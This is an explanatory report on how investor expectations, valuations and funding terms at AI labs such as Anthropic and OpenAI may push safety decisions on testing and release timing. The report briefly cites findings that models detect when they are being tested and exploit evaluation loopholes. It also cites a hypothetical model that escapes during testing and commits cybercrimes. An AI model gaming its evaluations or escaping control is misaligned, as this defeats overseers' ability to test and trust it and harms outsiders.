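# Investor return expectations and safety decisions at AI labs

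## What are investors in AI labs paying for, and what would repay them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the day. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), have sold shares at prices that value each company at more than a trillion dollars. Those prices make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast for years. Safety work can slow that growth, because a lab that spends another month testing a model, or refuses to sell it to some customers, loses sales, at least for a while. This gives reason to suspect that investors' expectations push labs to cut safety work short. Most of the evidence on this is hard to understand without knowing how the shares are priced, who buys them, and how much a lab must earn for the buyers to profit.

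### How the shares get their price

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so the only price anyone can observe is the one from the latest sale. Usually that sale is a funding round, in which the company creates new shares, sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price and keeps the money. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The new investors bought about 6.7% of the company, and the price they paid per share was used to value the rest.

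Some announced valuations include the newly invested cash ("post-money") and others exclude it ("pre-money"). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, or $840 billion post-money. OpenAI expected more investors to join, and in June Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) gave OpenAI's last valuation as $852 billion.

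In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, often an employee, sells shares to someone else. If the company organises the sale, it is called a tender offer. The company receives none of the money, so the sale doesn't fund computers or research, but it produces a new share price and gives the seller cash. Garfinkle described competition for Anthropic's shares on this market as "rabid" in the spring of 2026, while OpenAI's were less in demand.

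An initial public offering puts a company's shares on an exchange, where anyone can buy them and the price changes throughout the day. The company must first publish a prospectus with its accounts and a list of risks. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The offering mainly raised new money for the company. Anthropic (2026) reports that, at closing, it sold about 1.1 billion new shares and received $91.6 billion, while existing holders sold 23.6 million shares worth about $2 billion. A group of chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of new shares privately at the same price.

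Even with a public share price, a company's total value can be disputed. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, cited the prospectus as showing that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6% of the company. That implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion. The larger valuation presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued to employees and to lenders who may take shares instead of repayment. Amazon's remaining convertible notes would account for about $128 billion of the gap.

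### Who buys, and for how long

Investment firms including Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks led the May 2026 round. A traditional venture fund has about ten years to return its investors' money, so it needs an opportunity to sell its shares, usually a stock market listing. A fund that invests late in a company's time as a private business may be looking only a year or two ahead. Large asset managers also invested in the September 2025 round, which Fidelity co-led and funds affiliated with BlackRock joined (Anthropic, 2025).

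Sovereign funds invest on behalf of a state and have no such closing date. GIC (2026), which manages reserves for Singapore, invested in Anthropic in 2025 and then led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue. It called this its "lifecycle investment approach", which suggests that it intends to stay invested if Anthropic goes public.

Technology companies that invest in AI labs can earn money from more than their shares. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all of it in non-voting shares. The two had invested roughly $51 billion by the time Anthropic listed. They also rent it computing power, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them into the 2030s, whether or not it uses what it has booked. Amazon and Google will have to spend some of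 that money building and running data centres, but they could still profit from Anthropic even if its share price didn't rise. Some technology companies also own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon put $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion into OpenAI's February round, and Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares in November. An investor with stakes in both labs gains more when customers buy more AI from every lab than when one lab overtakes the other.

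Labs pay employees partly in shares, and employees' investment horizon is the next chance to sell them. Public shareholders may hold for hours or decades, but all of them see new financial results every quarter. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Axios expected most large institutions to buy into the whole group of big AI companies rather than pick a winner.

### What the labs earn

Labs and journalists usually quote run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. The period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). When a company is growing quickly, its run-rate is much higher than the revenue it has actually earned. Anthropic announced a run-rate above $47 billion in May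 2026, but its revenue for the whole first half of that year was $16.3 billion, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

The run-rate was not false, though. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a later article on the amended filing, gave second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. A subtler problem is that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. In June, Rolfes (2026) warned in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, that this makes the figure look better than it should. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies.

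Rough early figures put Anthropic's valuation at around $18 billion in early 2024, according to a trade site's article, *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B*, and its revenue run-rate that January at $87 million, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Its valuation reached $183 billion in 2025 (Storyboard18, *$13 billion capital infusion boosts Anthropic's value to $183 billion*) and $380 billion in its February 2026 round (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, which also gives its run-rate). In November, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first $11 billion of OpenAI's latest round. OpenAI had first sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, and in December, with its growth slowing, it was still struggling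 to fill the round.

| Company and date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation per dollar of run-rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2024 | about $18bn | $0.087bn | about $207 | *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B*; InterCapital |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5bn | about $1bn (January) | about $61 | Storyboard18 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183bn | $5bn | $37 | Anthropic; Storyboard18 |
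| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | $27 | GIC; Axios |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | $21 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, listing at $83, November 2026 | $1.5tn | $68bn (third quarter × 4) | $22 | Krudy; Nolan |
| Anthropic, 4 December 2026 | about $2.2tn (45% above $83) | $68bn (third quarter × 4) | $32 | Forlini; Nolan |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | $852bn | $25–33bn | $26–34 | Garfinkle; Rolfes |
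| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25tn | about $50bn | $25 | Deutscher; Forlini |

Between early 2024 and May 2026 Anthropic's valuation rose about fiftyfold and its run-rate more than five-hundredfold. Investors who had paid for extraordinary growth got it, and until the listing each new group paid less per dollar of revenue than the last. Growth slowed over the same months, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that would still mean more than fourfold growth in a year. The two latest Anthropic rows use a quarter's average, so a run-rate taken from the latest month would lower their figures in the last column somewhat.

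Present profits explain very little of these prices, so buyers are paying for profits they expect later. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

### What a buyer at $965 billion needs

An investor who bought into Anthropic at a $965 billion valuation in May 2026 and wants a 15% annual return for five years needs the company to be worth about twice as much in 2031 (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), or $1.94 trillion. The revenue needed to support that valuation depends on how much buyers will then pay for each dollar of yearly revenue, which the investor has to guess. At ten dollars, Anthropic would need about $194 billion in yearly revenue, roughly four times its May 2026 run-rate.

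For a company whose run-rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 alone, four times in five years sounds modest. The answer depends heavily on the guess, however:

| Return wanted | Company value needed in 2031 | Revenue needed at 5× revenue | At 10× | At 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $1.55tn | $311bn | $155bn | $78bn |
| 15% a year | $1.94tn | $388bn | $194bn | $97bn |
| 25% a year | $2.94tn | $589bn | $294bn | $147bn |

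Going from 15% to 25% raises the revenue needed by half. Going from ten times revenue to five doubles it.

Rolfes gets a much larger number than $194 billion by starting from free cash flow (what is left after running costs, taxes and investment) rather than from a multiple of revenue. Rolfes assumes that investors want 12% a year and that the company's free cash flow grows by 3% a year forever once it matures. A mature company is then worth 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about eleven times its annual free cash flow. Rolfes works back from $965 billion to free cash flow of $120–135 billion in 2030. If 30 to 35 cents of each dollar of revenue end up as free cash flow, that takes $345–450 billion of revenue, at least seven times the 2026 base in four years.

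Rolfes's investors want a lower return than the 15% investor but need about twice the revenue, because Rolfes uses a lower multiple. That multiple is eleven times cash flow, or a bit under four times revenue when cash flow is a third of revenue. Anyone who counts on ten times revenue in 2031 is assuming that buyers then will still expect rapid growth. I find Rolfes's version more sobering, and its most likely range for the company's value was $550–875 billion, below the valuation the May investors had just paid.

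Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy just before the listing that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Investors who find a valuation too high mostly stay away, so the shares end up with those who expect the most growth.

By 4 December, the May investors' stake had about doubled on paper, reaching the five-year target in about six months. But someone who bought that day and expects the same return starts from a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. For that buyer to earn 15% a year, with Anthropic valued at ten times revenue, the company would need roughly $437 billion of revenue by the end of 2031, more than six times what it was earning in the third quarter.

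None of this is debt, so if revenue falls short, the shareholders lose money and Anthropic keeps the cash it has already raised. Valuation pressure, the push on a company's decisions from needing to grow into its valuation or justify a higher one, therefore has to reach managers in other ways, such as through the need to sell more shares next year or the conditions attached to money already taken.

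### Three views of what investors want

Such pressure might change a lab's decisions about how long to test a model, whether and when to release it, which customers get it, what safeguards to include, and how many staff and how much computing power to assign to safety. Labs make some of these decisions in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger, so loosening a framework is also a safety decision. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

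Many critics hold that investors push against safety. Investors have paid for growth by a certain date, and one who plans to sell next year will not bear the losses from an accident in five years. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a public purpose and the people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Axios thought this could lead some investors to value the shares lower. If the critics are right, we should see labs shorten testing and loosen policies as valuations climb, and investors complain when a lab delays a release.

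Alternatively, investors may hardly care about safety. A fund with a small stake in every AI company has little reason to study any one lab's testing policy, and a safety team may cost too little to notice beside operating expenses of $17.5 billion a quarter. If so, a lab's safety record should have no particular relation to its fundraising, and where standards have slipped, the cause would be something else, most obviously competition between labs.

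Investors may want safety out of self-interest. Businesses pay for models they can rely on, and a serious accident could expose a trillion-dollar holding to lawsuits and regulation. The trade site's article on the May round attributes part of Anthropic's rise to its reputation as the more predictable, safety-focused alternative to OpenAI, and Anthropic announced that some of the money would go to safety research. Both are weak evidence, because the article makes the judgement in passing and Anthropic is describing itself. Stronger evidence would be investors asking for safeguards that reduced a lab's revenue, or paying more for a stake in a lab after it adopted safeguards.

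## How could a high valuation change a safety decision?

A high valuation changes a safety decision, such as whether to delay a release, only if it changes what the people making the decision stand to gain or lose. Economists worked out several ways this can happen, most of them decades before ChatGPT. Some push a company towards speed and others towards caution, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold at a particular lab.

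### Needing the next round

A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep selling new shares, and buyers look hard at recent growth. If two extra months of testing push a launch past the close of a funding round, the lab goes to investors with weaker figures. It may then have to accept a lower price or buy fewer computers than it planned. Stein (1989) argued in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that, well before a sale, managers who know they will have to issue shares begin to favour this year's earnings over the company's long-run value.

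A lab with enough cash doesn't have this problem. Anthropic's listing brought in about 200 times its latest quarterly operating loss, so it could delay a launch for months without raising more money, although its spending commitments to Amazon and Google run into the 2030s. OpenAI is more exposed because it was still trying to fill its funding round in December. The problem also goes away if investors are so keen that a late launch doesn't lower the price they offer, or if they take the delay as a sign of good management.

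### Results that outsiders can see

Most of Stein's paper is about a subtler problem, in which managers raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. This can happen even at a company with plenty of cash and clever shareholders. In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a random part that vanishes the next year. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. Managers can add an amount b, which investors can't see, to this year's total by "borrowing" from next year, for instance by skipping an investment that would have paid off later. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b), which rises more and more steeply as b grows.

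A company run for the long term would borrow nothing, because even the first dollar costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return that shareholders require. But suppose the managers expect to sell a fraction π of their shares at this year's price. They then borrow until the cost of one more dollar reaches

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r),

where α is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast. Take r as 10%, π as a tenth and α as a half. The right-hand side comes to 1.83, so the managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. A long-term owner would stop at $1.10.

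Investors expect managers to raise current earnings at the expense of future ones, so they subtract the expected amount from the earnings a company reports. Managers do it anyway, even though nobody gains, because a manager who didn't would face the same markdown and the company would look worse than it really was.

At a lab, the skipped investment could be an extra two weeks for staff to attack a new AI model to find its flaws, or a slow release to a few customers at a time. In Stein's model, managers cut only the investments that outsiders can't observe. Outsiders can read a lab's safety framework, but they can't easily tell how hard its testers tried. If the same thing happens at labs, we would expect safety effort to fall while the published policy stays in place.

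Stein thought that young companies would suffer less, because their current earnings reveal little about products that don't exist yet. With α at a tenth, the $1.83 falls to $1.34. Labs' current profits also explain very little of their valuations, but this doesn't exempt them, because their investors watch revenue growth instead. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models that case. A manager who cares about the current share price favours sales growth over profit margins when investors pay more attention to growth. Investors in turn have good reason to watch growth more closely once they know that the company is pursuing it. A lab valued at 25 times its run-rate revenue therefore has a reason to raise its run-rate, and launching earlier does that.

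One serious objection, from *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, is that a share price can rise as soon as investors learn of a worthwhile project, so a trader who sells next week still profits from it. Impatient shareholders therefore do harm only if something also keeps them from seeing the investment or believing in it. That is plausible for safety work, because investors can't easily see the accidents it prevents.

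The other objection came from Michael Jensen, the economist Stein was answering. Jensen argued that shareholder pressure is healthy and that managers who complain about it want to keep spending as they please. A sceptic could make the same argument about a lab's large safety team. Stein replied that investors can't observe everything managers do, so their pressure can cut useful spending along with the waste.

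### Work that is easy to count

Pay can produce a similar distortion inside the company. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They assumed that the worker finds effort equally burdensome whichever duty it goes to, so every extra hour goes to the duty that pays more. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and good writing. If an employer cares enough about the duties it can't measure, its best contract may be a flat wage, even if it can measure the others accurately.

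Labs can count revenue, users and benchmark scores, but not the disasters they avoid. Their next-best measure of safety is testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Labs also pay people partly in shares, whose price follows revenue, users and benchmark scores.

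Equity probably gives most staff little incentive to skip a safety test, because one engineer among thousands barely affects the share price. The incentive is strong for the few executives who decide launch dates. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two remedies. An employer can put tasks that are hard to measure in a separate job with a flat wage, or it can replace incentives with rules. A separate safety team that can block a release combines both. The pressure then falls on whoever sets that team's budget and decides how much computing power it gets.

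### Losses that stop at the owners' stake

A company's owners can't lose more than they invested. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling imagined an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and asks to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur would pick projects with a very small chance of a huge payoff, because the lenders would bear nearly all of the loss if the projects failed.

They then considered an owner choosing between two projects with the same average payoff, one safe and one risky. If the owner borrows by promising the safe project and then switches to the risky one, he moves wealth from lenders to shareholders. This only works if the lenders don't expect the switch. If they do, they pay less for the debt at the start, and the owner bears the cost.

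Labs have raised most of their money by selling shares, so they have few lenders to exploit. But they could also shift risk onto the people an AI accident might hurt, who never negotiated a price for bearing it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)L. But a company with assets of y, less than L, can lose only y, so if it is neutral towards risk it minimises x + p(x)y instead. For example, if an electricity company has $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do $2 billion of damage, a device that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the public but only $1 million to the company.

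For a lab worth more than a trillion dollars, this route matters only in a catastrophe. Damage of $10 billion would hurt, but the lab could pay for it. But a valuation isn't cash, and after a terrible accident the shares would presumably collapse just as the victims' claims arrived, so courts could recover far less than the lab was worth the day before.

A company's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. If courts hold it liable only when it was negligent, it can avoid all liability by taking proper care. Shavell showed that this strengthens the incentive enough to produce the right level of care even when the company's assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. But this requires courts to determine what proper care is, which is difficult with a new technology.

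### Why a richer lab might be more careful

In Shavell's analysis of strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes, a company with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. By this reasoning, Anthropic has had more reason to be careful as its valuation has risen.

A company that fails loses its expected future profits as well as its present assets, and those profits make up most of a frontier lab's valuation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect of this potential loss on safety depends on which kind of failure managers fear. The paper argues for compulsory catastrophe insurance, and its author works at a company that underwrites AI. In the model, managers who mainly fear ruin through lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while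 those who mainly fear running out of money because of poor profits take less care than Shavell's limit alone would produce. Studies of financially strained firms have found less safe products and more workplace injuries. A lab that needs cash every year is closer to the second case.

The prospect of a government rescue would weaken the fear of ruin. Trout notes that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail after a disaster, and a higher valuation probably makes a rescue more likely.

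Customers are another source of caution, because a business that builds on an unreliable model pays for its mistakes. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety that buys. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves money but now and then gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays in fines or lost reputation. The provider first chooses an amount n of safety training data. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, adds k of its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit. Each firm's cost per unit is

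a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's data fits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data does.

Tsoy's main result is that competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the industry gains much less than the firm does. Dividing one of Tsoy's formulas by another shows that with five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. But more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because extra rivals also shrink each firm's profits, and with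 them the amount worth spending on safety.

In the main version, the provider bears none of the accident costs and invests in safety only because firms pay more for a safer model. Bargaining gives it only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than its customers would collectively like to pay for. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider raises the provider's fees but leaves safety unchanged. With β at 1, a market four times as large makes the firms aim for twice as much safety data, which halves avoidable accidents per use. Because uses quadruple, total avoidable accidents still double.

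Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data reliably reduces, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that no firm gains a lead by launching early, and it includes no investors. It therefore supports the claim that business customers pay for reliability, but it doesn't show whether a lab would postpone a dangerous release.

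Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples of the second kind is a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits serious cybercrimes. No customer pays a premium to prevent that. Trout finds that even when customers are the victims, companies tend to take less care if buyers can't see how safe a product is.

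### Putting numbers on a delay

Suppose a lab worth V can release a model now or test it for longer. The delay would cost the lab 2% of V. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company and do harm worth 10V to everyone else. The extra testing would remove that risk.

The owners expect to lose 1% of V by releasing and 2% by waiting, so they release. The expected loss to society from releasing is 0.01 × (V + 10V), or 11% of V, so waiting would be better for society. Waiting is better for the owners only if the chance of an accident is above 2%, but it is better for society at anything above 0.18% (2 ÷ 11). If the chance is between those figures, sensible owners who wish nobody harm will release even though society would be better off if they waited.

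The valuation, V, appears on both sides and cancels out, so a lab worth $20 billion and one worth $2 trillion make the same choice. It therefore isn't enough for critics to point to a huge valuation, or for defenders to say that a huge company has more to lose.

The 2% is roughly what owners lose if all the company's future earnings arrive seven and a half weeks late and they want a return of 15% a year. If they want 25%, they lose 3.2%. At any valuation, owners who want a higher return lose a larger percentage from a delay, so they have less reason to be patient.

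The result changes when the cost of delay grows more slowly than V. The chance of an accident is still 1%, so the owners' expected loss from releasing is $1 billion at the smaller lab and $10 billion at the larger one.

| How the cost of delay changes | Lab worth $100bn | Lab worth $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $5bn | $5bn to wait: release | $5bn to wait: wait |
| Stays at 2% of V | $2bn to wait: release | $20bn to wait: release |
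| Rises from 0.5% to 5% of V | $0.5bn to wait: wait | $50bn to wait: release |

A missed funding round is the most likely reason for the bottom row. If a lab's next release has a 3% chance of destroying it and waiting would cost 2% of its value, its owners would rather wait. But if the delay also brings a 10% chance that a round the lab depends on will fail, and that failure would cost 30% of its value, the expected cost of waiting rises to 5% and the owners release. The risk of a failed round is greatest when the valuation is high relative to revenue, because new investors must then believe in still more growth. OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it asked for in its latest round. Permanently losing customers to a rival would also raise the cost of waiting, whatever the lab's valuation.

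A fund that owns shares in every large company also bears some of the harm a release does to other companies. If a fraction s of the outside harm falls on its other holdings, releasing costs it 1% × (1 + 10s) of V in proportion to its stake, which exceeds 2% once s passes a tenth. Waiting costs it less than 2%, because some of the lost sales go to other labs it owns. Broad funds should therefore be among the most cautious owners. But they have to notice the risk and have votes to use, and a fund with 1% of a lab gets only 1% of the benefit from studying its testing. The fund's calculation also leaves out harm that doesn't affect any company's finances, such as most of the suffering in a pandemic.

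All of this assumes the lab knows the chance of an accident, but it has to guess. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. If the true chance is 1% and the lab's leaders believe it is 0.1%, they will release even if they care about everybody's losses as much as their own.

### What would tell the three views apart

If these routes operate, they should leave traces that differ according to whether investors push against safety, hardly care about it or want it.

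| What to look at | Investors push against safety | Investors hardly care | Investors want safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| When safeguards weaken | In the months before a funding round or share sale | No link to fundraising; perhaps after a rival's launch | Safeguards tighten before a sale |
| After the lab has raised plenty of cash | Testing gets longer again | No change | Safeguards grow because new owners ask for them |
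| Funding contracts | Deadlines or penalties tied to growth | Neither growth targets nor safety conditions | Conditions on testing and safeguards |
| When the lab delays a release or refuses a customer | Investors complain, or pay less in the next round | No reaction beyond the lost sales | Investors support it, or pay more |
| Share price on news of a delay | Falls by more than the lost sales are worth | Falls by about what they are worth | Falls by less, or rises |

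A lab whose investors have never mentioned safety may still be under a good deal of pressure. In Stein's model, managers cut long-term work without being asked, because they know which figures buyers will look at. The dates of a lab's decisions are therefore better evidence of pressure than its investors' statements, though dates can mislead when a funding round and a rival's launch fall in the same month. Google's lab is a useful comparison because it can draw on its parent's profits instead of funding rounds.

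If a lab's share price rose after it announced a safety programme, that would show that investors like the programme, but the lab could still be turning down many others worth doing. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and Jensen took this as evidence that managers don't underinvest to please shareholders. Stein replied that managers who reject all but the very best projects will announce only excellent ones, so investors will welcome each announcement all the more.

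## Do the terms of funding penalise delay?

A funding contract can make a lab lose money directly if it delays a release. Investors often pay in instalments, called tranches, and hold back the later ones until the company meets a condition. If the condition were a launch by a fixed date, two more months of testing could cost a lab billions of dollars. Most of these contracts are private. Amazon and Anthropic have had to file some of theirs with the US securities regulator, with many of the important figures blacked out, and journalists have described others, citing unnamed sources.

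### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computers and staff. It capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of the sum invested, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the investment for its first investors and expected to negotiate lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). TechCrunch calculated that the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only after $1 billion in returns.

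Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their financial stake. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that it was under no obligation to make a profit. It also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that left too little room for safety, though investors might then get nothing.

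These terms did not penalise OpenAI for releasing more slowly. No investor could demand a payout by a set date, and each had agreed in writing that they might lose their whole stake because of the mission. None of the later terms that have become public protect delay as clearly.

Later investors got much lower caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investment. It also cites 2023 press reports that OpenAI would raise the cap by 20% a year starting in 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change when the post appeared.

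### How the cap changed the value of speed

An investor who wants 15% a year values a dollar that arrives a year late at 87 cents. For the $10 million stake with a cap of 100 times, a year's delay therefore costs the investor 13% of the payout's value.

| What the stake would be worth without a cap | Payout with the cap | Payout without it | Cost of a year's delay with the cap | Cost without it |
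|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times ($500m) | $500m | $500m | $65m | $65m |
| 100 times ($1bn) | $1bn | $1bn | $130m | $130m |
| 500 times ($5bn) | $1bn | $5bn | $130m | $650m |

Lifting the cap makes speed more valuable only if the stake grows past 100 times the original investment. At 500 times, it adds about $520 million to the value of each year saved. With a cap of nine times, the highest single-digit multiple, the payout is $90 million in every row and a year's delay costs about $12 million. Lifting that cap would add more than $50 million to the value of each year saved, even at 50 times.

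Delay reduces the value of the payout by 13% in every case, so the cap didn't make investors more willing to wait for their money. It had a larger effect on their willingness to gamble. Suppose a careful lab would certainly multiply the stake by 100, while a lab that rushed would have a 30% chance of multiplying it by 500 and a 70% chance of ruin. Care would bring both capped and uncapped investors $1 billion. Rushing would bring an average of $300 million with the cap and $1.5 billion without it, so only the uncapped investor would want to rush. Without the cap, rushing pays the investor better whenever its chance of success is above 20%, but with the cap it never does.

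A cap can't restrain an investor who is still far below it. If being careful would certainly return 20 times the investment and rushing offers a 30% chance of 100 times, both investors prefer to rush. OpenAI's first investors were probably far below their cap for years. If the company was worth $3 billion in 2019, their stakes would have reached 100 times their original value at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI reached in March 2025. New shares reduced their percentage of the company, so they would have reached the cap even later. The single-digit caps would have mattered much sooner.

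The reported 20% yearly increase in the cap would have given some investors a reason to wait. An investor at the cap who could collect $1 billion this year could collect $1.2 billion next year. Discounted at 15% a year, that is worth $1.04 billion today, so the investor would have gained by waiting, as long as the company stayed valuable enough to cover the larger payout. If the reports were right, removing the cap took away that incentive.

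Under OpenAI's profit cap, any return above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit. If a $10 million investment had returned 500 times its value, or $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received $4 billion. When OpenAI dropped the cap, the strongest financial interest in very large outcomes passed from a charity with a safety mission to investors.

### Money that depended on removing the cap

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't reorganise within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached* gave a similar account, credited to the *Wall Street Journal*. No contract is public, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* described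 repayment as mandatory, while the other two reports described it as a right that investors could choose whether to use.

Another term got less attention. Techyes' *Openai funding round thrive capital 6 billion* (2024), which appears to repost another outlet's story, cites Reuters as reporting that a further investment would follow if OpenAI "hits a revenue goal". The evidence is thin, but this is the only reported condition on OpenAI's money that a late product could obviously have endangered.

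That December, OpenAI said it wanted to change its structure because investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" when the sums are this large (Fortune, 2024). Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its funding, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, published the terms of its investment in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The investment would be up to $40 billion at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, with up to $10 billion of it coming from co-investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances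 early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to the people with claims on them, and a recapitalisation replaces one set of claims with another. In practice, OpenAI had nine months to turn capped claims into ordinary shares.

The condition put $20 billion of financing at risk, but losing it would have cost OpenAI less than $20 billion, because OpenAI would have kept the shares it had promised in exchange. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap. Its loss would then have been the difference between SoftBank's price and whatever those investors offered after it missed the deadline.

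OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of two states. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation whose shareholders can earn unlimited returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26% and an oversight role, and Microsoft held about 27%. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that SoftBank paid the rest of its investment on 26 December.

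Under the published terms, OpenAI could have spent all of 2025 testing models, released none of them, and still received the full sum from SoftBank, as long as it changed its legal form in time.

### Money that waits for a listing or a milestone

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the terms outlined in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US regulator, Amazon was to pay $15 billion on 31 March. It must pay the other $35 billion when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first, and the obligation lapses at the end of 2028.

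Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) is the contract itself, but Amazon blacked out its most interesting parts, including the definition of the milestone, the "Specified Events" that can release Amazon from paying, and the conditions about the two companies' commercial agreements. The commitment also ends if a separate, unpublished agreement to collaborate on products ends.

Shortly before the signing, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the milestone could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches human abilities. Reuters couldn't verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. GeekWire took Altman's answer as a sign that there was no such clause: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But a deal that doesn't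 stop at AGI could still include a payment that begins there, which is what Muppidi and colleagues had described. The milestone remains unknown. If it is technical, faster research would bring OpenAI $35 billion of financing sooner.

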